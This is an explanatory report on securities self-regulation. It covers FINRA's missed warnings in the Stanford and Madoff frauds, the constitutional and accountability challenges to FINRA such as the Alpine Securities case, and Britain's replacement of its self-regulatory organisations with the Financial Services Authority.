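A certificate of deposit (CD) is a bank deposit that pays interest for a fixed term. American banks' CDs are very safe because the federal government insures them up to a limit. Stanford's bank was in Antigua, where the government did not guarantee deposits. His Houston brokerage, Stanford Group Company, sold the bank's CDs to investors. The bank claimed to put the money in safe, liquid assets, but it put much of it in risky investments that were hard to sell. The SEC estimated that investors had bought $7.2 billion of the CDs, and a court-appointed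 receiver said in 2009 that most of the money was permanently lost. A jury convicted Stanford in 2012.

In a July 2005 letter to FINRA, an SEC lawyer showed that the bank's results were implausible. The bank claimed to have earned 12.4 percent in 2002 with at least 40 percent of its money in stocks, in a year when world stock indices fell by about 26 percent. If *x* is the return on the other 60 percent, then

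0.4 × (−26) + 0.6 × *x* = 12.4,

so *x* is about 38 percent. The bank would have needed to earn this on bonds and similar assets that it described as high-quality. It also paid Stanford's brokerage 3 percent of each deposit every year, which it had to earn before making any profit.

FINRA had been receiving warnings for two years by then. Its committee counted at least five credible sources between 2003 and 2005.

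| Date | What FINRA had | Check it could have made | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | A former employee's claim that the firm pushed him to move clients into the CDs | Interview him | The case reached the Dallas office, whose files show no follow-up |
| September 2003 | An anonymous insider's letter alleging a "massive Ponzi scheme" | Ask the firm what the bank owned | An analyst thought FINRA lacked jurisdiction and sent the letter to the SEC |
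| December 2003 | A routine examination: 68 percent of the firm's revenue came from the CDs | Ask how the bank could pay so much | The file shows no questions about it |
| December 2004 | An email about a second former employee, who said the firm fired her for refusing to sell the CDs | Interview her | The official who received it could not later recall it |
| April–May 2005 | A routine examination: returns that the lead examiner found hard to believe | See whether customers sold stocks to buy CDs | He came to think that the SEC had taken over the case |
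| July 2005 | The SEC's letter | Test the claimed returns and question the firm's staff | FINRA staff did not think they could prove that the CDs were securities |
| 2007 | A routine examination: 43 percent of revenue from the CDs | Any of the checks above | The examiners thought the 2005 inquiry had dealt with the matter |

### Were the certificates securities?

The federal securities laws do not normally cover an American bank's CDs, because banking regulation and deposit insurance already protect the customer. In the 1980s a federal appeals court treated some Mexican CDs the same way because it thought Mexico's bank regulation protected depositors well enough. Whether the laws covered Stanford's CDs therefore depended on how well Antigua protected Stanford's depositors. The SEC's lawyer thought Antigua's protection was unlikely to match America's.

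FINRA's Dallas office never properly analyzed whether Stanford's CDs were securities. Its enforcement lawyer relied on cases about American CDs that brokers resell. An examiner without legal training, helped by a paralegal, compared the SEC's arguments with those of Stanford's lawyers. A colleague in Washington spoke to FINRA's general counsel's office by phone for about five minutes and didn't mention that the bank was offshore. Neither person on the call knew that $1.5 billion was at stake, because the Dallas report had omitted the figure. The report concluded that FINRA could not adequately prove that the CDs were securities, though it noted elsewhere that Antiguan law gave depositors priority over other creditors for only $20,000.

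The committee accepted that the legal question was debatable. It also found that FINRA could have acted without answering it:

- If customers sold stocks to pay for the CDs, any fraud was connected with a sale of securities. FINRA's examiners had not checked for this, but later found customers who had done it.
- FINRA could have used its rule on "just and equitable principles of trade," which it had even applied to a broker who misused a co-worker's credit card.
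- Stanford was the brokerage's sole director, so FINRA could have questioned him personally about the bank.

The second of these options went unused because of a mistake. 

Defenders count ethical rules like this one among the main advantages of SROs. But the head of the Dallas office wrongly thought FINRA could use the rule only when a firm had also broken another one. Her office's inquiry ended in a $10,000 fine over misleading brochures.

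FINRA's Boca Raton office investigated Stanford more effectively under the same rules. It began examining the firm's Miami branch in December 2007. Although FINRA's Dallas office had told it there were no red flags, it decided to pursue the CDs whether or not they were securities. Its examiners twice demanded details of the bank's investments, interviewed former employees, and in January 2009 visited six branches unannounced. They learned that only Allen Stanford and one colleague knew what the bank had done with most of its money. FINRA gave its evidence to the SEC, which sued Stanford on February 16.

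Boca Raton was also slow. It waited nearly eight months between its two demands for the bank's records, and it moved faster only after Madoff's arrest. Dallas could have learned much more from the brokerage without seeing the bank's books, though the committee did not claim that Dallas would have proved the fraud in 2005 if it had tried harder.

### The SEC had more power and also failed

The SEC could inspect Madoff's advisory business and subpoena outsiders, and it had better warnings than FINRA. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz 2009), given to the Senate, reports that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. FINRA's committee found no sign that FINRA had received any, and the SEC never passed its complaints on to FINRA. Two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one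 of the teams. Both teams were inexperienced and accepted implausible answers.

Several private investors did better than the examiners, despite having no legal powers. They looked into Madoff's strategy and decided not to trust him, partly because they could not find anyone who traded options with him. Madoff reassured hesitant clients by telling them that the SEC had examined his firm, so the failed inspections helped him raise money.

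The SEC suspected Stanford even earlier. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2010) found that the agency's Fort Worth office had been aware since 1997 that he was probably running a Ponzi scheme. The SEC did not stop him for more than a decade.

FINRA's narrower reach is a weakness specific to self-regulation. FINRA could not compel Stanford's bank to produce records, and its employees had learned to drop a case when they doubted their jurisdiction. Believing the suspect, using inexperienced staff and failing to share information are evidently not specific to self-regulation.

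Critics of self-regulation usually expect favoritism, and there were grounds to suspect it in these cases. Madoff had chaired Nasdaq, and his brother had been vice chair of NASD's board. Bernerd Young, who had run FINRA's Dallas office until 2003, became head of compliance at Stanford's brokerage in 2006. FINRA's committee found no evidence that these connections affected its examinations. The inspector general cleared the SEC of improper influence, although an SEC official who had worked on a Madoff examination later married Madoff's niece. The committee's finding is weaker than the inspector general's because its lawyers did not interview Young or anyone else outside FINRA.

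Having two regulators may have made the Stanford case worse. In June 2005 an SEC official told FINRA that the SEC was having difficulty pursuing Stanford and would send the matter to FINRA. The head of FINRA's Dallas office was shocked that the SEC, which had subpoena power, would ask for help from FINRA, which did not, but she didn't tell the SEC this. When the SEC's letter arrived, FINRA's lead examiner misread it to mean that the SEC was handling the CDs, so he stopped looking into them.

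### Reforms after 2009

FINRA's committee wanted FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance" on data from member firms. It recommended confirming some information with outsiders such as banks and auditors, and comparing a firm's filings with one another. It also wanted lawyers to decide difficult legal questions and senior managers to hear quickly about large suspected frauds.

FINRA had already opened an Office of the Whistleblower in March 2009, given examiners more training on fraud, and begun reviewing employment disputes for allegations like those against Stanford. It then set up an Office of Fraud Detection and Market Intelligence to handle serious cases centrally. FINRA's *2009 Year in Review* also mentions checks on how firms look after customers' assets when they act as both broker and adviser.

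The SEC's examination office accepted all 37 of the inspector general's recommendations on its work. These included verifying a sample of transactions with an independent third party, reviewing each tip within 30 days, and giving examiners direct access to SROs' databases. The changes would address the specific mistakes in the Madoff examinations if examiners followed them.

Congress has not given FINRA authority to enforce the Investment Advisers Act. The committee thought that with an adviser examination program, FINRA might well have caught Madoff after he registered as an adviser in 2006. The program would at least have made examiners read his registration. But the SEC already had authority to enforce the Act, as well as a complaint that explained the fraud in detail, and it still did not check his trades.

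There is little public evidence on whether the reforms worked. By September 2009 the whistleblower office had made 12 referrals to the SEC, but that count does not show how many frauds it found or missed. The lack of another known fraud on Madoff's scale is also weak evidence, since his firm had an excellent examination record until he confessed. FINRA could provide better evidence by publishing how often its examiners confirm firms' records with third parties, how often the records turn out to be false, and how long the Ponzi schemes it finds had been running.

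## Constitutional and accountability challenges to FINRA

Brokers who challenge FINRA in court often argue that it uses government power without the limits the Constitution places on the government. FINRA replies that it is a private corporation under the SEC's supervision. Courts have mostly sided with FINRA, but in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the case. Several other challenges were still pending in the fall of 2026.

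### Private status and official immunity

FINRA has described itself in court as "a private corporation that the government did not create and does not control." On that view, the government does not have to appoint its officials, and it can hold hearings without a jury. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, does not cover FINRA. People can ask the SEC for records it holds about FINRA, but the act exempts reports on examinations of financial institutions from disclosure.

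FINRA has claimed a more official status when its own powers were not in question. Judge Justin Walker, dissenting in part in the D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024), pointed to a 2014 case in which FINRA had claimed that its rules had the force of a federal regulation. FINRA is immune from private damages suits over its regulatory work, as the lawsuit over the 2007 merger showed. Courts have reasoned that an SRO does work the SEC would otherwise do, and that nobody could sue the SEC for damages over that work. The limits of this immunity are still in dispute. *FINRA's 'Absolute Immunity' Claim Fails, Broker-Dealers Say* (Ruscoe, 2026) reports that two firms accuse FINRA of interfering with their applications to join Nasdaq while it pressed them to settle a case.

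In *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), Russ Ryan of the New Civil Liberties Alliance objects that FINRA "cannot claim to be both" a government actor and a private corporation. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because immunity depends on the kind of work an organization does, while most constitutional duties depend on whether it is part of the government. But together they prevent a broker from collecting damages from FINRA or invoking the Bill of Rights against it, so his main protection is an appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

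### From coal prices to horse racing

The private nondelegation doctrine allows a private body to exercise government power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a new coal law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal agency could approve, reject or change them.

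FINRA's rulemaking resembles the second coal law, since the SEC approves most rules before they take effect and can rewrite any of them. FINRA's enforcement is harder to defend on this ground because its staff investigate a firm, charge it and decide the case before the SEC has any say.

Courts have disagreed about a similar arrangement in horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private organization, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC could not change the Authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power, and the Sixth and Eighth Circuits rejected challenges to the amended law. In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld the rulemaking provisions but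 struck down the enforcement provisions, because the Authority could investigate and bring cases with little FTC supervision until the cases were over.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the role of a private company that helps run a federal fund for telephone and internet service. It then told the Fifth and Eighth Circuits to reconsider their decisions on the Authority. If courts followed the Fifth Circuit's 2024 reasoning, FINRA would have to argue that it is under closer control than the Authority, since the SEC can remove FINRA's executives, restrict its activities and revoke its registration.

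### The expulsion of Alpine Securities

Alpine Securities is a broker-dealer in Salt Lake City. Its finances worsened in 2018, which it blamed partly on an SEC case that ended in a $12 million penalty. It replaced a $100 annual account fee with a fee of $5,000 a month. Customers complained, and FINRA brought charges in August 2019.

In March 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine's fees were unreasonable and that it had charged well over 10 percent on many trades, although FINRA's guideline is 5 percent. Alpine had also seized customers' securities and withdrawn more than $600,000 without authorization to pay an affiliate. The panel expelled Alpine, told it to stop charging the fees and ordered restitution, which came to more than $2.3 million according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine's appeal within FINRA put the expulsion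 on hold, but the order to stop charging the fees took effect immediately, and Alpine chose not to appeal that order to the SEC.

Alpine sued in October 2022, claiming that FINRA was unconstitutional. In April 2023 FINRA began a second case, alleging that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times and collected over $4 million in forbidden charges. This time FINRA used an expedited procedure, in which the hearing is held within days and FINRA can decline to hear an internal appeal. An expulsion would take effect at once, even if Alpine appealed to the SEC.

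On November 22, 2024, the D.C. Circuit held that this procedure probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine. Because almost every firm has to belong to FINRA, expelling Alpine would in effect ban it from the industry. The SEC could reverse the expulsion later, but it had taken more than two years to decide one recent appeal. FINRA's lawyer said Alpine could reopen if it won its appeal, but the court thought it unrealistic to expect a firm with no income to survive that long.

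The government pointed out that the SEC could suspend an expulsion during an appeal, but the firm would have to ask for this and show, among other things, that it was very likely to win. The SEC had taken two weeks to grant one such request and three months to deny another. A decision to suspend a penalty also doesn't settle whether the penalty is right. FINRA could therefore put Alpine out of business before any government official had approved its decision.

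The court let FINRA continue the hearing but prohibited it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits or the deadline for an appeal had passed.

### What the court left undecided

The ruling was a preliminary injunction, which protects a party while its case continues, and it covered only expulsions in expedited cases. The court thought most other FINRA penalties could still take effect before SEC review, because FINRA can return a fine or lift an order. A barred individual might differ from an expelled firm, because the individual can find other work during an appeal. The court did not question expulsions that the SEC has already upheld, and it assumed without deciding that FINRA is private.

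Judge Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding. He argued that FINRA exercises executive power whenever it investigates, prosecutes and judges firms that must by law join it. The majority answered that FINRA was enforcing only its own rules against Alpine, and that stock exchanges had fined members and held hearings long before Congress regulated them. That answer is weaker when FINRA enforces federal securities law, as it often does.

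Alpine asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department called it an "especially poor vehicle for review" because Alpine had already won relief on the nondelegation argument, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The Court denied the petition on June 2, 2025 (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, 2025).

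FINRA has since changed its rules to require SEC review before an expulsion takes effect, but sources differ on which expulsions the change covers. AltsWire reports that it applies to expedited expulsions, while Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* describes it as covering every expulsion of a firm. The difference matters to firms in ordinary cases, including Alpine, which FINRA's appeal committee has now expelled in its original case.

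In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal district court in Washington, dismissed Alpine's lawsuit. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts and held that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth, which concerned jury trials. She considered FINRA a private body subordinate to the SEC. She also wrote that NASD began "without any government intervention," which is hard to reconcile with the law Congress passed in 1938 to make such an association possible. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

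### Who appoints FINRA's officials

The Constitution requires the president to appoint "officers of the United States," usually with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the president, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers alone. An officer holds a continuing government position and exercises significant federal authority. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's in-house judges were officers. Judge Walker compared FINRA's hearing officers to them when the D.C. Circuit granted Alpine an emergency injunction in 2023, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. FINRA's board chooses the chief executive, who supervises the office of hearing officers.

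FINRA's defenders can point to *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), in which the Supreme Court distinguished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from private SROs, which the government neither creates nor staffs. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that inspects auditors. Congress created it and the SEC appoints its members, and both sides accepted that the members were officers of the United States. The Court held that Congress could not limit the SEC to removing them for cause when the SEC's own commissioners had similar protection.

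Zac Morgan thinks this distinction puts form above substance. He works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes FINRA in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that FINRA enforces federal law and works as the SEC's "sidekick," so properly appointed officers should run its examinations and enforcement. Judge Howell, however, held that nobody at FINRA is an officer of the United States.

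On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president can remove FTC commissioners without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If the same reasoning applies to the SEC, which supervises FINRA, the SEC becomes more accountable to an elected president, which may help FINRA against a nondelegation claim. The decision does not settle whether anyone at FINRA is an officer, but if a court found that FINRA's officials were, their independence from the president would be harder to defend.

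### Jury trials

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil lawsuits. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, it must sue in court, where the defendant can have a jury. The Court reasoned that the claims resembled common-law fraud and that the penalties were meant to punish. FINRA also fines people for fraud in its own hearings, but it is unclear whether the amendment applies to a private body.

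Eric Smith owned most of a company whose subsidiary was a FINRA member, and he directed the subsidiary's brokers to sell bonds using misleading documents he had prepared. Four investors put in $130,000. FINRA barred him and ordered him to repay the money, and the SEC upheld the decision. According to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026), the Sixth Circuit held that FINRA had authority over Smith because he controlled a member firm, even though he had never registered.

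The Sixth Circuit refused to decide whether Smith should have had a jury, because he had not raised the issue before the SEC. Still, the majority wrote that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial. One judge asked whether Congress can make brokers give up that right as a condition of doing business. Another thought the court should not have commented on a question it could not decide. *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge* (Bantz, 2026) reports that the court declined to rehear the case in July 2026.

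The investor Mark Cuban had supported Smith's request for a rehearing. In a brief excerpted in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Mark Cuban, Top Legal Advocates Back NCLA Case for Jury-Trial Rights* (2026), he argued that small firms cannot afford to litigate first before an agency and then in court, so they settle. Two rounds are expensive, but a broker who contests a FINRA penalty has to appeal to the SEC before going to court anyway, and adding a constitutional objection to that appeal costs little.

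Some brokers now raise these objections at the start of their cases. FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026) concerns a respondent who demanded a jury, asked for dismissal on appointment and nondelegation grounds, and accused FINRA's adjudicators of structural bias. The question may soon reach the Supreme Court. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that a penalized broker asked the Court in October 2026 to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines, arguing that it was "futile" to go to the SEC first.

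Even a broad victory for brokers might leave industry bans in place. Mondaq's *SEC Administrative Courts Survive Industry Ban Challenge* reports that a district court allowed the SEC to seek such bans in its own proceedings, without a court deciding first.

### Due process and compelled testimony

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process and from forcing people to incriminate themselves. To use either protection against FINRA, a broker must show that FINRA is a "state actor," meaning that the law treats its conduct as the government's.

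Suppose FINRA and federal prosecutors are both investigating a broker for fraud. If FINRA demands his testimony under Rule 8210, he can answer, knowing that FINRA may share the transcript with the prosecutors, or refuse and be barred from the securities industry. A government employer could not fire him just for refusing to give up his right to silence, but FINRA can bar him because courts have generally not treated its demands as the government's. He has a better argument that the right protects him if he can show that prosecutors directed FINRA's questions.

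Brokers argue that FINRA is effectively part of the government because it punishes people for breaking federal law, compels them to join and can end their careers. Judge Howell held that the SEC acts for the government when it upholds a FINRA penalty, but that this does not make FINRA's own hearing government action. In *Kim v. FINRA*, another judge in the same court also thought FINRA was probably acting privately, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet*.

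A ruling that FINRA is a state actor might change its investigations more than its hearings. The Exchange Act already requires "a fair procedure," with notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, but it does not give brokers a right to silence during an investigation.

### How FINRA's daily work could change

| If courts held that | Effect on FINRA's work |
|---|---|
| The SEC must review every expulsion first | An expelled firm could keep trading for months or years, unless the SEC acted quickly or brought its own case |
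| The SEC must supervise investigations and charges | SEC staff might have to approve complaints and follow more than 1,000 open investigations |
| FINRA's hearing officers are officers of the United States | The government would have to appoint them, and some firms could demand new hearings |
| Fines for fraud require a jury | FINRA would have to send those cases to the SEC or seek other penalties; cases about poor records or supervision might stay in-house |
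| FINRA is a state actor | It could no longer bar a broker just for invoking his right to silence, and its demands for records would face more challenges |

Changing how FINRA's hearing officers are appointed would probably disrupt FINRA less than having the SEC supervise every investigation. Congress could let the SEC's commissioners appoint the officers, who could then work much as they do now. If the SEC had to direct each investigation, FINRA would lose much of the speed and independence that Congress wanted from a private regulator.

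In a pending Delaware lawsuit, Boustead Securities, Sutter Securities and a former chief executive seek government control at an even earlier stage. They sued to stop a FINRA case against them. According to Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026), they argue that a public complaint from FINRA can cut off a firm's access to the market before the SEC has considered the case. The constitutional question is whether a private employee may decide to bring such a complaint. The harm alone does not show that FINRA's complaints are unconstitutional, because prosecutors' charges can also ruin a business before trial.

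### Abolishing FINRA or relying on the SEC's review

Some critics want to abolish FINRA. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 policy plan, proposed doing so and moving its work to the SEC. A 2025 article, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), called SROs an "administrative state inside the administrative state." These critics argue that Congress should not be able to avoid constitutional limits by giving government powers to a corporation. They also object to FINRA's secrecy, since it does not have to answer requests for its records as a government agency would.

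In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds.

Moving FINRA into the SEC would solve the private nondelegation problem and bring its staff under appointed commissioners. It would not solve the jury problem, because *Jarkesy* applies directly to the SEC, so more cases would have to go to court. The SEC would also have to take on FINRA's employees and operating costs. Industry fees could still cover these costs, but Congress would control the budget. A government agency might also have more trouble enforcing FINRA's broad ethical rules, because courts could find them too vague.

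In the Washington Examiner piece, Joseph Hoefer draws the opposite lesson from the Alpine case, arguing that "meaningful government review" stops a private regulator from becoming a private government. Judge Howell likewise stressed that the SEC can change any FINRA rule and independently review any FINRA penalty. The D.C. Circuit noted that in 2021 the SEC had set aside every finding and sanction against Alpine's affiliate, Scottsdale Capital Advisors. The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine* reports that the reversal overturned $1.6 million in fines and a lifetime ban on the firm's founder.

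Scottsdale's lawyers called that result "extremely rare," but its rarity could mean either that FINRA usually gets cases right or that the SEC defers to it too much. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other challenges, calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it relies on the record from FINRA's hearing, where brokers have fewer ways to present a defense than in court. Most cases end in settlements, which the SEC seldom reviews because firms that settle cannot appeal.

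Delay is the best-documented weakness. FINRA took four years to investigate Frank Black and his North Carolina securities firm and impose sanctions of more than $70,000, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance. Black then waited four years for the SEC to decide his appeal, and another two while FINRA reconsidered part of the case and the SEC ruled again. A district court ruled in March 2026 that he must pursue his claims before the Fourth Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026). Courts might not treat delay as a reason to cancel a penalty. *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities* (Foretek, 2026) reports that judges seemed unpersuaded in October 2026 when a defunct brokerage complained about the SEC's slow review of sanctions from 2013.

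Courts sometimes make the SEC take its oversight role more seriously. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the SEC had given only a "boilerplate" reason for refusing a broker-dealer's request to abolish FINRA's arbitration rules (Mealey's, *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition*, 2026). Congress could go further without abolishing FINRA. It could set deadlines for the SEC's decisions, require the SEC to check a random sample of settlements, and extend the Freedom of Information Act to FINRA. These changes would make the SEC's review more useful to brokers and FINRA more open to the public, but they would not satisfy judges who believe only government officers may investigate and prosecute violations of federal law.

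## Why Britain replaced its self-regulatory organizations with a state-backed regulator

Between 1997 and 2001, Britain abolished its SROs for investment firms and gave their work to a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). This is roughly what FINRA's strongest critics want the United States to do. The SROs had lasted less than 14 years. Scandals had discredited them, although the Bank of England was at least as much to blame for one of the best-known scandals. The FSA then had serious failures of its own, and Parliament broke it up in 2013.

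### The system created in 1986

Until the 1980s, the London Stock Exchange governed itself with little basis in law. After several financial scandals, the government asked a law professor, Jim Gower, to review investor protection. According to Taylor's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, Gower thought an agency like the SEC would be ideal, but opposition from the City of London made it politically impractical. He proposed a system of SROs instead.

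The *Financial Services Act 1986* made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to run an investment business without authorization. A firm could get authorization by joining an SRO. A new body, the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), decided which SROs to recognize and supervised them. It recognized the first three between December 1987 and January 1988 (Hansard 1988, the official record of Parliament), and two more followed. The table combines descriptions from Brazier's *Regulatory hierarchy* and Good Returns' *Registration the UK experience*.

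| Original SRO | Firms it covered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The Securities Association | Stockbrokers and securities dealers | Merged into the Securities and Futures Authority (SFA) |
| Association of Futures Brokers and Dealers | Futures and options firms | Merged into the SFA |
| Investment Management Regulatory Organisation (IMRO) | Managers of pension funds and other large portfolios | Survived until the FSA took over |
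| Life Assurance and Unit Trust Regulatory Organisation (LAUTRO) | Companies selling life insurance and unit trusts, a kind of mutual fund | Replaced by the Personal Investment Authority (PIA) in July 1994 |
| Financial Intermediaries, Managers and Brokers Regulatory Association (FIMBRA) | Independent financial advisers | Replaced by the PIA in July 1994 |

Britain divided firms among several SROs by type of business, rather than having a single body like NASD. Each SRO had to stop its members from doing business outside its scope unless they were authorized elsewhere to do it. A firm that managed pension funds and also traded futures for customers could therefore need to belong to two SROs. Britain's Stock Exchange no longer regulated its member firms, although the New York Stock Exchange still regulated its own.

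The supervising body, the SIB, also differed from the SEC in that it was a private company using powers transferred to it by the government. It covered its costs through a levy on the SROs and professional bodies (Estates Gazette, *What is the effect of the Financial Services Act 1986 on investment businesses?*), so the industry paid for both tiers.

The SIB had fewer ways to control an SRO than the SEC has. It could revoke an SRO's recognition, normally with at least three months' notice, or ask a court to order the SRO to meet its obligations. Unlike the SEC, it could not censure an SRO or remove its executives. The *Financial Services Act 1986* originally also let the SIB rewrite SRO rules that gave investors too little protection, although the SRO could challenge the change in court. Parliament replaced that power with a narrow version in 1989.

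### Personal pensions

In the mid-1980s the government introduced personal pensions, which workers could take with them from job to job. Insurance companies sold about eight million of them between 1988 and 1995. Salespeople persuaded some of the buyers to leave good pension schemes at work.

Suppose a nurse earned £15,000 a year and her employer paid another £1,500 a year into her pension (these numbers are invented). By switching to a personal pension, she would give up her employer's contribution and probably a pension that rose with inflation. In exchange, she would get an uncertain investment return, minus the insurer's charges. Some insurers paid their sales staff only by commission, so the salesperson might earn nothing unless she switched.

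The rules already required salespeople to recommend suitable products. According to Taylor's *Financial Services and Markets Act*, a 1993 report for the SIB estimated that as many as 1.5 million pensions had been mis-sold and that compensation would cost about £4 billion. The industry disputed these figures, which depended on assumptions about investment returns and what each buyer had needed. But a later review of individual cases suggested that compensation would cost at least twice as much.

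Customers also waited years for compensation. In May 1997 the new Labour government said that companies had paid only 7,000 of 600,000 victims, or about 1 percent (Hansard (1997)).

### The Maxwell pension funds

Robert Maxwell, who owned the *Daily Mirror* newspaper, died in November 1991. His companies' pension funds were then found to be missing about £450 million, according to *Lamont takes regulators to task* (Nisse and Durman, 1992). *Pensions Law Reform After Maxwell* (Ellison, 1993) put the theft at about £500 million.

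IMRO regulated two Maxwell companies that managed pension money. The chancellor of the exchequer, Norman Lamont, told Parliament in July 1992 that the SIB had found "serious deficiencies" in IMRO's supervision of both (Hansard (1992)). IMRO also admitted failings in its own report. According to The Independent's *View from City Road*, IMRO should have asked more questions about how Maxwell's companies lent out shares.

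Lamont pointed out that IMRO's job was to regulate fund managers, not to ensure that pension trustees met their wider duties under trust law. This limits IMRO's share of the blame but does not excuse poor supervision of the managers. IMRO and the SIB had also complained that trust law was unclear, but the SIB concluded that this had made no material difference.

The *Financial Services Act 1986* required every SRO to have enough resources to monitor its members. When the SIB recognized IMRO in 1988, it already had concerns about IMRO's monitoring staff and regulatory style, as Durman reported. After the theft, the SIB considered withdrawing recognition, which it had never considered for any SRO, but decided to press for a new chief executive instead. By May 1993, IMRO had new leaders, more monitoring staff and a method for concentrating on riskier firms (Hansard, 1993).

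### Barings

Barings, one of London's oldest merchant banks, collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, had lost £827 million on futures and options and hidden the losses in a secret account. He also managed the staff who settled his trades, so he could falsify the records that should have exposed him.

The Bank of England supervised Barings as a bank, the SFA regulated its securities business in London, and authorities in Singapore oversaw the exchange where Leeson traded. Taylor uses the case to show how hard it was for any one regulator to see all the risks of a group that combined banking and securities. But the Bank of England had been state-owned since the 1940s and had the main responsibility for the group's safety, so Barings is weak evidence against self-regulation and better evidence against dividing one company among several supervisors.

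### Which failures came from self-regulation?

Overlapping bodies contributed most clearly to the failure at Barings. They may also have slowed the response to pension mis-selling, because LAUTRO regulated the insurers' sales forces while FIMBRA regulated independent advisers. Andrew Large, who became the SIB's chairman in 1992, complained that market manipulation was the business of many bodies "with nobody feeling responsible" (The Independent). Merging SROs could solve this problem without abolishing self-regulation, and Britain had already begun to merge them.

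Labour also blamed weak sanctions. It argued that the SIB could do little to an SRO except withdraw its recognition, which was too drastic to be a credible threat because the SRO's members would lose the authorization that came with membership. The SEC has the same difficulty with FINRA. Labour's argument overlooked the SIB's power to go to court, and the SIB's pressure on IMRO shows that it could force changes without going to court. Large thought he could carry out his reforms under the existing law. Pension victims were compensated slowly, which suggests that he was too optimistic, though any regulator would have needed a long time to assess hundreds of thousands of individual sales.

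The rules already prohibited the mis-selling, so a power to rewrite them, like the SEC's, would not have prevented it. Prevention required someone to inspect the sales forces and punish the companies that broke the rules.

Industry control may explain why the SROs did too little of this, as economic theory would predict. The act required their governing bodies to include enough independent people to balance the public's interests against the members', but it did not require an independent majority. Darling's 1993 parliamentary motion, *Failure Of Self-Regulation Of Financial Services*, called for regulators with a majority of people representing the public interest. Taylor warns that Labour's explanation "can be disputed in a variety of ways." Proving it would take records of board members blocking or delaying cases. The Independent argued instead that although people from the industry sat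 on the SROs' boards, too few of them carried out inspections, where their experience would have been useful.

The Maxwell case looks more like ordinary supervisory error. IMRO had too few people monitoring firms and did not focus on the riskiest ones. It could fix both faults without changing who owned or ran it. The SIB also failed to act on its early doubts about IMRO, an error that a government agency could have made too.

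### Gordon Brown's decision

The Conservative government considered a single statutory regulator in 1993 and rejected it. Lamont accepted Large's view that the benefits were uncertain and that another upheaval would be costly, and he wanted the SIB to supervise the SROs more actively instead. Some SROs did not welcome this, and the chairman of both FIMBRA and the future PIA worried that the SIB would start "second guessing" them (The Independent).

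After Labour won the election of May 1997, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, told Parliament on May 20 that the two-tier system was inefficient, confused investors and did not make clear who was responsible for what. He also argued that the lines between banks, securities firms and insurers were blurring. A bank could have five regulators, he said, and some companies' compliance departments had grown almost as large as their marketing departments. He said a fully statutory system would put the public interest first, reduce costs and raise public confidence. He still wanted to keep the industry involved and to regulate professional markets more lightly than sales to the public.

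Brown also wanted to prevent another pensions scandal, but ministers played down the connection and emphasized efficiency (The Independent). Timing mattered too, because the government had just given the Bank of England control over interest rates and could use the bill for that reform to move banking supervision to the SIB. Labour had often held up the SEC as a model, but Taylor points out that this ignored how much the SEC relies on SROs.

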